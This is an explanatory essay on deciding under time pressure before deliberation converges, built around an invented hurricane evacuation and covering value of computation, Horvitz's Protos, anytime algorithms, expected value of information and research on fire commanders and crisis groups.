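# Decision support when a deadline arrives before deliberation has converged

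## What happens when a decision is due before thinking is finished

Decision support means collecting the facts relevant to a choice, working out what each option would lead to, and setting out the risks. Staff and outside experts have long provided it, and AI systems now do too. This work usually finishes before the choice is made, but sometimes the decision is due while the analysis is half done, a fact is missing, or the advisers still disagree. The people in charge then have to judge how much more thinking the decision deserves, and what to do if time runs out first.

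In this invented example, a hurricane is approaching a low-lying coastal town of 9,000 people with one road inland. It is 2 p.m. If the hurricane strikes, the sea will cover the road at about 5 a.m. Emptying the town takes eleven hours, so the mayor must order an evacuation by 6 p.m. or give up on a full one. Forecasts differ on whether the storm will come ashore near the town or turn out to sea. The mayor can consult an emergency manager, a hospital director, two forecasters on the phone and an AI assistant.

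Eleven hours is a realistic clearance time, the emergency planners' term for the time from the decision to evacuate until the last car reaches safety. In Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The science that goes into emergency evacuation orders* (2023), Craig Fugate, a former head of the US disaster agency FEMA, put it at under twelve hours for some small towns and up to two days for the Florida Keys.

All the thinking, analysis and discussion that come before the mayor's choice are deliberation, whether people or machines do them. Deliberation has reached convergence when more of it would no longer change the recommended action. That is a weaker condition than certainty. Suppose the mayor would evacuate at any chance of flooding above 10%. This figure is the action threshold, the probability of a threat above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. If the analysis so far puts the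 chance somewhere between 20% and 50%, nobody knows the true figure, but every figure in the range leads to the same order. With a range of 5% to 30%, more work could still change the answer. (All this assumes that nobody disputes the threshold, and people often do.)

Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, described Protos, an experimental system for urgent medical decisions. Protos kept narrowing the upper and lower limits on the probability of a disease, and could stop once the same treatment decision was best for every value between them. It could also stop sooner, when the value of computation (the expected gain from computing a little longer minus the loss from the delay) fell to zero.

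### Three kinds of time limit

A hard deadline is the moment after which an option no longer exists. The mayor's is 6 p.m., after which a full evacuation is no longer possible. The sea and the road determine that time, so arguing in the town hall can't change it. Smaller options, such as moving people to the upper floors of the school, have later deadlines.

Waiting does harm well before six, though. Fugate pointed out that people do not like to leave home at 3 a.m. and do better in daylight, so each hour of hesitation pushes more departures into the night. The value lost for each unit of time before action is called the cost of delay. Losses can grow steadily even without a deadline. A patient in intensive care who is short of breath may get worse by the minute, though there is no particular minute at which treatment stops being worthwhile. Horvitz and Rutledge used an emergency physician's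 estimates to measure such losses in micromorts per second of delay. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death.

In a 1987 paper, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz treated delay and deadlines as separate factors in deciding how long a program should compute. The two call for different behaviour. Someone who has a hard deadline and loses nothing by waiting may as well think until shortly before it, leaving a margin for mishaps. If there is no deadline but waiting does steady harm, the person has to work out when to stop. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) defines the stopping point as the point after which further thinking loses more through delay than it gains.

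Other deadlines are set by people who could move them. The bus company wants the mayor's answer by 4 p.m. because its drivers' shift ends then. If a phone call moves the deadline to 5:30, the mayor can see the 5 p.m. forecast before answering.

Legislators move deadlines too. The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, was due to impose duties on many "high-risk" systems from 2 August 2026, including stand-alone systems used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amendment that delayed the duties for these stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The amendment delayed them until August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices. The law takes full effect that year, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Danish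 Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to have technical standards and guidelines ready before companies had to comply.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time. This criticism is compatible with the official reason for the delay, which was that the standards were not ready. Sixteen months may well be enough to finish them, but will not settle whether the rules are too strict, because that disagreement was never about missing standards. Extra time is useful if it will be used to address the cause of the delay. However, people who have seen one deadline move may not hurry to meet the next. The National Law Review warned organisations against reading the amendment as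 a broad pause.

Mistaking one kind of limit for another can lead to bad decisions. A mayor who treats the bus company's 4 p.m. deadline as fixed will needlessly decide without the new forecast. If the mayor assumes that the 6 p.m. limit has some slack, as most official deadlines do, cars will still be on the road when the water arrives.

### Missing the deadline is also a choice

If the mayor has given no order by six o'clock, everyone stays. This is the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody decides by the deadline. It is then too late for a full evacuation, even though the mayor may feel that the question is still open. The result for the town is the same as if the mayor had considered the order and refused it.

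The philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe*, called a choice of this sort a forced option, one with "no standing place outside of the alternative". Whether to evacuate before six is forced, because waiting until after six has the same result as deciding to stay. Whether to go out with an umbrella or without one is not forced, since a person can stay at home. The lecture ends with a passage from the jurist James Fitzjames Stephen about people caught on a mountain pass in blinding snow. A wrong path may kill them, but "If we stand still we shall be frozen to death." James was defending religious faith, but a reader can accept his point about waiting without accepting that defence.

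James advised waiting for the evidence when nothing forces a choice and little depends on it, and thought this covered nearly all scientific questions. Law courts are different, because a judge has to rule on the best evidence available at the time. The mayor has to do the same, with much less time than a judge.

The default, staying put, isn't necessarily wrong, and it will have the better result if the storm turns away. The danger is that nobody examines it. The staff can easily spend four hours on the harm an evacuation order might do, because someone has proposed it and others have objections, but nobody has to propose staying. The staff can correct this by listing the default with the other options and estimating its probabilities and losses.

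### Why the deliberation has not converged

At 2 p.m. the emergency manager is still combining the flood maps with the tide tables and the list of residents who have no car. One forecaster wants to wait for the 5 p.m. forecast. The hospital director opposes the evacuation order whatever the forecast shows, because moving a dozen frail patients could kill some of them. All three ask for more time, but more thinking would mainly help the emergency manager.

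The manager has all the information the calculation needs but has not finished the analysis, and a fast enough computer would already have the answer. Horvitz's 1987 paper is about this situation. Its main example is a program that must work out the probability of a dangerous condition from a patient's symptoms. With unlimited computation, the program would produce the exact probability. More computing time or faster hardware brings it closer to that figure, as more staff would in the town's case. Horvitz argued that under time pressure an approximation is often worth more than a complete analysis, because the complete one comes too late to be of much use.

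At 2 p.m., a forecaster cannot tell from the maps exactly where the storm will be at midnight. Someone has to take new measurements or wait. Waiting has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open so that later information can be used. But storm forecasts improve only as the time left to evacuate shrinks. "If we wait until we have certainty, it will be too late," Fugate said. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* centres on this trade-off.

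Waiting for more information helps only if the information could change the decision and will arrive in time. Suppose a mayor is deciding whether to order an evacuation, and a new forecast is due at 5 p.m. The forecast is worth waiting for if some possible results would lead the mayor to evacuate and others would not. If the mayor would give the order either way, waiting uses up three hours of daylight without changing the decision. A forecast due at 11 p.m. would come too late to help, however accurate it was.

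The hospital director's objection is about values. Even if everyone in the room accepts a one-in-four chance of flooding, the director may still think that deaths the town causes by moving people count for more than deaths it fails to prevent, and no forecast bears on that. James held that we can learn from science what exists, but must consult what Pascal called the heart to compare the worth of things. The two forecasters, by contrast, disagree about models. They have the same data but trust different accounts of how storms turn. The hurricane will show at around 5 a.m. which account did better this time.

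Researchers on long-range planning call such conditions deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term as a situation in which experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" the right model of a system, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. This definition covers both ignorance and disagreement. A person with four hours left is better off separating the two, because a measurement can sometimes resolve ignorance, while a dispute about values may continue long after the deadline.

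Talking can still help a little. Two people who seem to differ over values may find that they were looking at different maps, so their dispute was about a fact. Once such misunderstandings are cleared up, further argument mostly repeats what has been said, and somebody with the authority to decide has to do so over an objection. One way to find out which problem the town has is to ask each holdout what would change their mind. The emergency manager will name a calculation and the forecaster an observation, but the hospital director may well answer that nothing would.

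### What an AI assistant can do

An assistant helps most directly with unfinished analysis. It can combine the maps, the tide tables and the list of residents far faster than the manager can by hand. Users can often set its reasoning effort, which is how much an AI model thinks before it answers; in other cases the model adjusts this itself. High effort suits a question that comes up at 2 p.m., but at 5:50 a rough answer is more useful than a careful one that arrives at 6:10. Extra effort will not reveal where the storm will be at midnight, though it may well make the discussion of it longer and more convincing.

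The assistant can report how settled its answer is along with the answer itself. If it reports only "evacuate" or "25% chance of flooding", the mayor can't tell whether another hour of work could reverse the advice. It would be more useful to report that the advice to evacuate holds unless the chance of flooding falls below 10%, and that one unfinished check could still bring it that low. It also helps to give a provisional recommendation early and then improve it. Horvitz wanted programs to work this way, producing partial results that gain value as the computation continues, so that a user who has to interrupt still gets something.

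When a fact is missing, the assistant can identify which observation matters most and when it is due, and propose an interim measure, which is an action that people can undo and that holds for a limited time while deliberation continues. At 3 p.m. the mayor could open a shelter inland, bring the buses to the school and ask people on the lowest streets to leave while it is light. Each measure needs a trigger, which is an observable condition, set in advance, that starts, changes or ends the measure. If the 5 p.m. forecast keeps the storm on course for the town, the mayor issues the full evacuation order; if the storm has clearly turned, the mayor sends the buses back. Undoing a measure does not recover everything. Horvitz defined a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of valuable resources", and even a cancelled evacuation uses fuel and some of the public's patience.

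The assistant should not settle disagreements over values. The mayor would be worse informed if it smoothed the hospital director's objection out of its summary, which it could easily do. It would do better to help the mayor record the decision as an explicit bet, with its probabilities, the dissents and the evidence that would show it wrong. The record might state that the town is evacuating on a one-in-four chance of flooding, that the hospital director dissents because of the risk to patients, and that the reasoning is wrong if the road stays dry in a surge of the expected height. The storm turning away would not show the bet was wrong, because the mayor had given that a three-in-four chance.

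Much of this work can be done before there is a storm. Fugate explained that officials in hurricane country map surge zones and calculate clearance times outside hurricane season. Horvitz proposed that computers similarly use idle time to solve likely or critical problems in advance and store the results as default actions. Under severe time pressure, a stored action may be more useful than anything the program could compute on the spot. The town's assistant could have finished the emergency manager's calculation in April. It could also have drafted a standing rule for the council to adopt, under which the lowest streets evacuate by default at six if a storm is near and no order has come.

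## Deciding when further thinking is no longer worth the delay

Under the usual stopping rule, a person keeps thinking while the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the loss from delay, then acts on the best answer so far. They stop when the value of computation, which is the expected improvement minus that loss, falls to zero. This often happens well before convergence, so a person following the rule will sometimes act knowing that more thought could change the answer.

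Suppose an engineer has to decide which of several buried pipes is leaking, using pressure records already on file. Choosing at once, the engineer would pick the right pipe 70% of the time. The records can never make the choice more than 95% reliable, and each hour of work on them halves the remaining distance to that figure. The chance of choosing correctly after t hours is then:

0.95 − 0.25 × 2^(−t)

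Digging up the right pipe immediately is worth 100 points, and each hour of delay reduces this value by a fixed amount. Digging up the wrong one is worth nothing. The expected score is the chance of being right multiplied by what remains of the 100 points. Each round of analysis takes an hour, so the engineer can stop only on the hour.

| Hours of thinking | Chance of being right | Expected points, delay costs 5 an hour | Expected points, delay costs 15 an hour | Expected points, delay costs 20 an hour |
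|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0 | 70.0 | **70.0** |
| 1 | 82.5% | 78.4 | **70.1** | 66.0 |
| 2 | 88.8% | **79.9** | 62.1 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 78.1 | 50.5 | 36.8 |

At a cost of 5 an hour, the engineer should dig after two hours. The second hour adds about 5.6 points through better accuracy and loses about 4.1 through delay. A third hour would add only 2.7 and lose 4.4. At 15 an hour the best stop is after one hour, though digging at once is almost as good. At 20 the engineer should dig immediately, despite a 30% chance of being wrong. (With freedom to stop at any minute, the best times would be about 1 hour 50 minutes, 29 minutes and 11 minutes.)

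### From Good to Russell and Wefald

The statistician I. J. Good defined "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as quoted by Russell and Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Type I rationality also maximizes expected utility but ignores deliberation costs. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1971 work for the distinction, while Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace it to a 1952 paper. In 1968 Good proposed using the idea to control how a chess program searches through possible moves.

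Horvitz and colleagues defined the value of computing for a further time t as the expected utility of the best action after that time, including any loss caused by the delay, minus the expected utility of the best action now. A program should act once this value is zero or negative for every t. It needs to check every t because ten more minutes of computing may be useful even when ten more seconds would not be.

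Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1989) applied the rule to single steps of a calculation in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. A game-playing program looks at positions that could follow from each available move, and most of them have no effect on which move it picks. Their program started with the positions it estimated would be most useful for choosing a move. At Othello, it soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from better selection of which positions to examine.

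Researchers now apply similar reasoning to language models. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Hammar and colleagues treated a model's repeated revision of its own answer as a stopping problem. Their stopping threshold does not depend on how many rounds of revision remain.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

The rule needs the kind of program Horvitz wanted, one that has a usable partial result whenever someone interrupts it. Dean and Boddy (1988) called these programs "anytime algorithms" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. Their answers improve predictably with time, and they can pause and resume with almost no overhead.

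Dean and Boddy describe a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects come into view from behind a partition at irregular intervals. A longer look at the image makes a correct classification more likely. If the belt speeds up or three objects arrive together, the robot has less time for each, so a method that always needs four seconds would sometimes fail to classify an object in time.

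A performance profile is a curve showing how good an algorithm's answer is expected to be after a given amount of time. The engineer's formula is a profile whose gains shrink from hour to hour, which Dean and Boddy called diminishing returns. Other profiles rise in a straight line, or stay at zero until the calculation is complete and then jump. When several problems with diminishing returns compete for the same processor, each slice of time should go to the problem it would improve most. Dean and Boddy also considered a case in which only the total time matters, such as a courier's time spent planning a route and driving it. The courier should stop planning once another minute of it saves less than a minute of driving.

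A profile averages over many problems, so it can hide a link between difficulty and value. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) found that a language model's late answers were worth about five times as much as its on-time ones, so multiplying average quality by the on-time rate overstated the value that thinking delivered.

### How Protos decided when to stop

Horvitz and Rutledge tried out the rule on simplified emergencies with their system, Protos. It stored its medical knowledge in a belief network, a diagram that links diseases to symptoms and gives the probabilities of the connections. Exact calculation on a large network can be very slow, so Protos split each problem into many simpler ones and started with those likely to affect the answer most. Until it had solved them all, it had only an upper and a lower bound on the probability of the disease. On a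 37-node intensive-care network, Horvitz and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds typically halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time.

The patient may get worse while the bounds tighten. Horvitz and Rutledge gave each combination of treatment and disease a utility, a number for how good the outcome would be, and let it decay with delay. This decay moves the action threshold, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. The threshold equals the harm of needless treatment divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of needed treatment. If needless treatment does 20 points of harm and needed treatment brings 80 points of benefit, the threshold is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. If delay reduces the benefit to 30 points, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. A doctor should therefore treat a patient with a 30% chance of the disease at the start, but not after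 the delay.

Protos repeated the following cycle:

1. It treated every probability between the current bounds as equally likely, so that the midpoint served as its present estimate.
2. It estimated how much narrower the bounds would be after another short period of computing, and considered the places where the narrower range might fall.
3. It found the best treatment for each of these possible results, using the utilities as they would be by then. It averaged the results and subtracted the value of acting at once on the midpoint.
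4. If the difference was positive, it computed for that period and began again. If not, it recommended the treatment that the midpoint favoured.

In one case, a patient had a very fast pulse and extremely low blood pressure. The cause was either congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, or hypovolemia, a dangerous shortage of blood volume. Heart failure is treated with a drug that removes fluid and hypovolemia with extra fluid, and either treatment can kill a patient who has the other condition. Protos computed for 115 seconds and recommended treating for heart failure. By then the lower bound had crossed the action threshold, so finishing the calculation could not have changed the advice.

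Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which raised the cost of delay. The value of treating heart failure now decayed as e^(−0.008t) instead of e^(−0.001t), with t in seconds. Protos gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before either bound had reached the threshold. It stopped so early because the treatment was losing value faster. After 115 seconds, the treatment would keep 89% of its value at the original rate but only 40% at the higher rate. After 30 seconds at the higher rate, it would keep 79%.

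A case of breathing difficulty followed the same pattern. Protos computed for 20 seconds when delay was more harmful and 40 seconds when it was less harmful, and both times it advised against a dangerous ventilation therapy. A complete analysis would have led to the same advice as the 20-second run.

These demonstrations used prepared problems, with no real patients. Horvitz and Rutledge acknowledged that other methods could solve both networks exactly in less time than theirs needed for a complete analysis. They used the slower method because its bounds tightened predictably. The cases show how the rule works and that it can stop early without changing the advice, but not how often it would do so in a hospital.

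### Looking only one step ahead

Protos evaluated only the next short period of computing, which can make useful thinking look worthless. Suppose another engineer is 80% sure that pipe A is leaking and 20% sure it is pipe B. Two independent analyses of the records are available, and each identifies the right pipe three times in four. If one analysis points to B, pipe A is still the better bet, at odds of 4 to 3. A single analysis therefore cannot change the decision, so the one-step calculation gives it no value. If both analyses point to B, the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of B and the engineer should switch. Doing both raises the chance of digging up the right pipe from 80% to about 86%.

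Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) also explained in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They proved that when every computation has the same fixed cost, the best possible rule continues whenever the one-step rule does. They also showed that stopping is certainly right if the one-step rule would stop now and in every situation that further thinking could lead to.

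Russell and Wefald's full definition avoids the problem. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates the value of a computation as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. This value is much harder to calculate. Russell and Wefald called the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program won while relying on it, so a rough estimate of what is worth thinking about can be better than none.

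Deciding when to stop is also harder when utilities decay over time. Horvitz and Rutledge saw the value of computation fall to zero and later become positive again, and small changes in the assumed decay sometimes changed the recommended action. A higher penalty for delay sometimes even made their program, Protos, compute for longer, because the threshold moved along with the tightening bounds and stayed between them. They responded by having Protos look two or more steps ahead. A person can similarly ask what the next hour or afternoon of work might change, as well as the next ten minutes.

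### The time it takes to decide how long to think

Deciding when to stop thinking also takes time. In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues studied a traveller's planning program that must choose between incomplete plans. Two plans each need five more minutes of work, and both will be useless in six minutes. Sharing the time equally would finish neither, so the program should spend it all on one. That case is easy, but Shperberg and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard even when the deadlines are known, which means that no known method solves every large problem quickly. They turned to approximations so that the program would not use up its planning time deciding how to divide it.

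Economists have worried that deciding how much to think leads to an infinite regress. If thinking takes time and effort, a rational person should work out how much of it to do, but working that out also takes time and effort, so the person should first decide how much to spend on that, and so on. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, traces this worry through the work of the economist John Conlisk back to Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 about a boy picking berries. Knight wrote that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth.

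Weatherson answers that people need to follow a good stopping rule but do not need to calculate that it is good. The boy can stop picking at the right moment out of habit. Russell and Subramanian had similarly argued that designers should look for the program that performs best on a given machine over all the situations it will encounter, without requiring it to find the ideal amount of thought for each decision.

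This avoids the regress, but it leaves open where the good rule comes from.

People can learn from practice when to stop deliberating. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional network to choose how long a game-playing program should plan at each position. They tested it on versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and other games in which the world moves on, or a player's clock runs down, while the program plans. Consulting the network takes a tiny fraction of the time that planning does, and across five games it did better than any fixed planning time. However, the network learned from a very large number of games, and a mayor may face only one or two hurricanes in a career.

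### Who supplies the cost of delay

The cost of delay can't be computed until somebody judges how bad the possible losses are. Horvitz and Rutledge obtained their figures by asking about an imaginary gamble. The expert pictures a treatment that either cures the patient instantly or kills the patient instantly and painlessly, and names the risk of death at which this gamble is exactly as good as ordinary treatment at a given time. If the answer is 2% for ordinary treatment now and 3% for ordinary treatment in ten minutes, the delay is equivalent to one percentage point of added risk, which is 10,000 micromorts, or about 17 per second. Rutledge, who created Protos with Horvitz, was the expert who answered these questions for it.

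In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (1997) asked trauma specialists to estimate from experience how a patient's chance of surviving a given type of injury changes with the delay before treatment. They combined these survival curves with the probability of each injury to calculate the expected cost of delayed action, which is the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. In one example, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely had a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed would make little difference. But there was a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, for which going to a trauma centre immediately would help, so this less likely diagnosis accounted for much of the urgency.

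Errors in this figure can matter a great deal. If the first engineer believes that delay loses 5 points an hour when it really loses 15, stopping after two hours gives 62.1 points instead of the 70.1 available. The opposite mistake gives 78.4 instead of 79.9. Overestimating the loss from delay is much safer than underestimating it in this example, because most of the benefit of thinking comes in the first hour.

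People who disagree about how much is lost by delaying may still agree about when to stop. For the engineer, two hours is best if each hour of delay loses between about 3.2 and 6.6 points, one hour is best between about 6.6 and 15.2, and digging at once is best above that. Colleagues who put the loss at 8 and at 14 points an hour don't need to settle their disagreement, since one hour is best at both figures. An AI assistant could work out these ranges and show them to the people deciding.

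### More thinking or new information

The value of computation applies to unfinished analysis, like the emergency manager's, and the value of information applies to facts that nobody has yet, such as the storm's path. Each has its own upper limit, and calculating both limits helps in deciding how to spend the time.

The limit for information is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is how much better a person could expect to do by learning the true state of the world before choosing:

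EVPI = E[max U(a, s)] − max E[U(a, s)]

U(a, s) is the utility of action a if the true state is s, E is the average over the possible states, and max means choosing the best action. In the first term the person learns the state before choosing, while in the second they have to choose one action for all states.

Suppose the mayor facing the hurricane loses 10 points by evacuating, whether or not the town floods, and loses 100 by staying if it floods and nothing if it does not. The mayor's action threshold is then a 10% chance of flooding. At a 25% chance, evacuating loses 10 points and staying loses an expected 25, so the mayor should evacuate. With perfect information, the mayor would evacuate only if a flood was coming, for an expected loss of 2.5. The EVPI is therefore 7.5 points, which is the most any forecast could be worth. Whether to wait for a real, imperfect forecast is a separate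 calculation. With these losses, the EVPI is highest, at 9 points, when the chance of flooding is exactly at the threshold.

Horvitz and colleagues defined a matching limit for thinking, the expected value of perfect computation, which is the value of having the finished calculation immediately and without using any resources. Suppose the emergency manager's unfinished analysis will put the chance of flooding at either 5% or 45%, with equal probability. At 5% the mayor would let people stay, with an expected loss of 5. At 45% the mayor would evacuate, with a loss of 10. The average is 7.5, compared with 10 for evacuating now, so finishing the analysis is worth at most 2.5 points. The other 5 points of the EVPI can come only from new observations.

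The EVPI also limits how much thinking is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues proved that, under the best stopping rule, the expected number of computations is no more than the EVPI divided by the penalty for each one. The engineer who is 80% sure of pipe A could gain at most 20 points from certainty. If the penalty is one point per analysis, the best rule would use no more than 20 analyses on average, even if an unlimited number were available.

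This limit applies to the average, and a single case can exceed it. Hay and colleagues gave the example of choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either one third or two thirds. The reasoner can simulate the uncertain option any number of times, with a small fixed penalty for each simulation. After one simulated success and one failure, the two possible rates are as likely as they were at the start. If another simulation was worthwhile then, it is still worthwhile now, however many the reasoner has already run. This argument depends on the penalty staying the same, so it no longer holds once a hard deadline is close.

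## How people decide in crises

Experienced fire commanders seem to know what to do, and when to stop assessing the scene and act, without calculating the value of further computation. Some crisis researchers have studied this ability and largely trust it. Others have studied presidents and their advisers, and recommend methodical discussion even in an emergency. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the emergencies they studied.

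### How fire commanders choose

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 challenging incidents. The interviews covered 156 decision points, moments when more than one action was possible. At 127 of them, the commander saw a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it. Commanders compared options at only 18. The researchers had expected commanders short of time to compare just two options, and had thought even this a radical idea. By their own estimates, commanders made 132 of the decisions in under a minute.

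Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy feel to the roof, that together fit a pattern learned from many earlier fires. The pattern suggests what is going on, what should happen next and what to do. If the fit is doubtful, the commander imagines carrying out the action and looks for problems. The commander goes ahead if the action works in imagination, and otherwise changes it or thinks of another.

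In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign below a highway overpass. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens at the front, and turning her over would have endangered her and the crew. Fastening it from behind would have strained her back. A rescue strap had the same faults. The commander then remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles easily from behind, and ordered one. Choosing the belt took less than a minute. But it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it, fortunately into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized only afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been better.

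This way of deciding shares the main advantage of Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithms, because a commander who runs out of time still has an action ready. Its weakness is that the commander may never think of a better option.

Recognition also helps when a situation stops fitting the expected pattern. An officer whose crew was spraying a fire at the back of a house noticed that the water had little effect and that the room was very hot and strangely quiet. The officer couldn't explain this but ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute because the main fire was in the basement.

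Fire commanders also have to judge how much to find out before acting. They call their first inspection of a fire the size-up. At a factory fire, one commander stopped the size-up after seeing flames come through a wall, which showed where to aim the hoses. Another went down alone to inspect a restaurant's basement, then lost time climbing back up to fetch the hose crew. Like Weatherson's berry-picking boy, an experienced commander can follow a good stopping rule without calculating it.

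The study relied on memory, sometimes of incidents more than five years old, and did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. The interviewers often had to supply the rejected options by asking what a foolish novice might have done. They also did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, so the results are better evidence of how experts make decisions than of the quality of those decisions.

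### When to trust an expert's first idea

Officers in the study compared options at 8 of 22 decision points during one unfamiliar fire, against 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. An oil tank had ruptured at a pumping station in midwinter and sent up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns, and nobody in them had seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day only planning. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. The fire took a week to contain, and they succeeded largely because of consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

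The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, best known for research on the errors of intuitive judgement, worked with Klein to find the conditions under which each was right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to be predictable, and a person who has had the chance to learn its regularities through practice and feedback. Feeling confident is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

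Few policy emergencies, taken as a whole, meet both conditions. A health minister in a new pandemic sees the effect of closing schools only weeks later, mixed with the effects of everything else that changed. A president may face only one nuclear crisis, and a mayor only one hurricane.

Some parts of these emergencies do meet the conditions. Weather forecasters make predictions every day and soon find out how accurate they were. An emergency manager who has cleared the same road for several storms has probably learned how long it takes. The mayor can reasonably trust this manager's quick estimate of the traffic, but the manager's hunch about where the storm will go deserves no special weight. It helps to ask each adviser how often they have made this particular judgement before, and how they found out whether they were right.

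### Procedure and outcome in 19 crises

The social psychologist Irving Janis studied emergencies more like the pumping-station fire, where no one has a ready pattern to follow. He developed a theory of "groupthink", in which a group overlooks facts and alternatives because its members conform and its leader stifles dissent. His remedy, which he called vigilant problem-solving, relies on advisers with different knowledge and a leader who invites objections, examines the risks of the favourite option and is willing to give it up.

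Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested whether careful procedure goes with better results. They examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973, and scored each for seven defects:

- leaving out serious alternatives
- leaving out important objectives
- failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice
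- searching poorly for information
- treating the available information with bias
- failing to reconsider rejected alternatives
- failing to plan for how the decision would be carried out and what might go wrong

Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out for American interests and for the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects in decision-making tended to end worse on both measures.

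This correlation does not prove that the procedure produced the result, because an easy crisis might allow both calm discussion and a good ending. The scores also depend on what participants and historians wrote down, and people may remember a success as more carefully planned than it was. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises, and found that the study's sources looked incomplete compared with newer evidence. He questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good procedure. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

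Later work supports the general finding. In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, and 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. How the group was structured and how it handled information were both related to the outcome, while features of the situation mattered very little. That makes the easy-crisis explanation less likely. But Schafer and Crichlow also coded their cases from written accounts, so Welch's worry about sources applies to them.

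Some parts of good procedure, such as going round the table once to ask for opinions, are quick enough to use even minutes before a deadline. Kelman, Sanders and colleagues describe an old laboratory experiment with groups in which only one member had the right answer to a problem. When the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, 76% of the groups got it right, compared with 36% when the leader was inactive.

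The main finding of *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014) is less favourable to Janis. The study interviewed twenty heads of US federal organisations, ten nominated by experts as outstanding and ten chosen at random. Both groups described fairly vigilant procedures. The outstanding executives differed mainly in valuing decisiveness more, and Kelman and colleagues suggested that "paralysis by analysis" may be at least as great a danger in government as groupthink. The sample was small, the executives described their own behaviour, and none worked in foreign policy. Still, the result points to a gap in the checklist of defects, which does not record whether there was time to avoid them. Failing to reconsider a rejected alternative, which is a mistake when a week remains, may be the right choice when only ten minutes remain.

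### How threat narrows thinking

People under threat may not use their time well. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton brought together research on individuals, groups and organisations. They argued that under threat, people tend to take in less information and rely more on what they already expect, and control tends to pass to fewer people at the top. Both changes make people more likely to repeat what they have done before.

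Falling back on a familiar response can help if the threat is also familiar, since the response probably works and people carry it out faster. It is dangerous when the threat only looks familiar. Suppose the coastal town has rehearsed its evacuation inland many times, but this time the flood comes from a failing dam up the valley. The rehearsed route then leads towards the water, and frightened officials are less likely to notice.

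Janis and Leon Mann described a similar effect in individuals. As *Beyond Fiasco* summarises their account, stress over a vital decision can lead people to search less, distort the meaning of warnings, forget selectively and make excuses for the course they are on. Klein and colleagues saw signs of this even in experts, who sometimes fought a fire for too long because they were reluctant to give up. In one case, a restaurant fire spread through a downtown high-rise, and the commander abandoned that building and several others to stop the fire at the alleys. A subordinate sharply disagreed and wanted to keep fighting the original fire, but the commander believed that doing so would have endangered the whole block.

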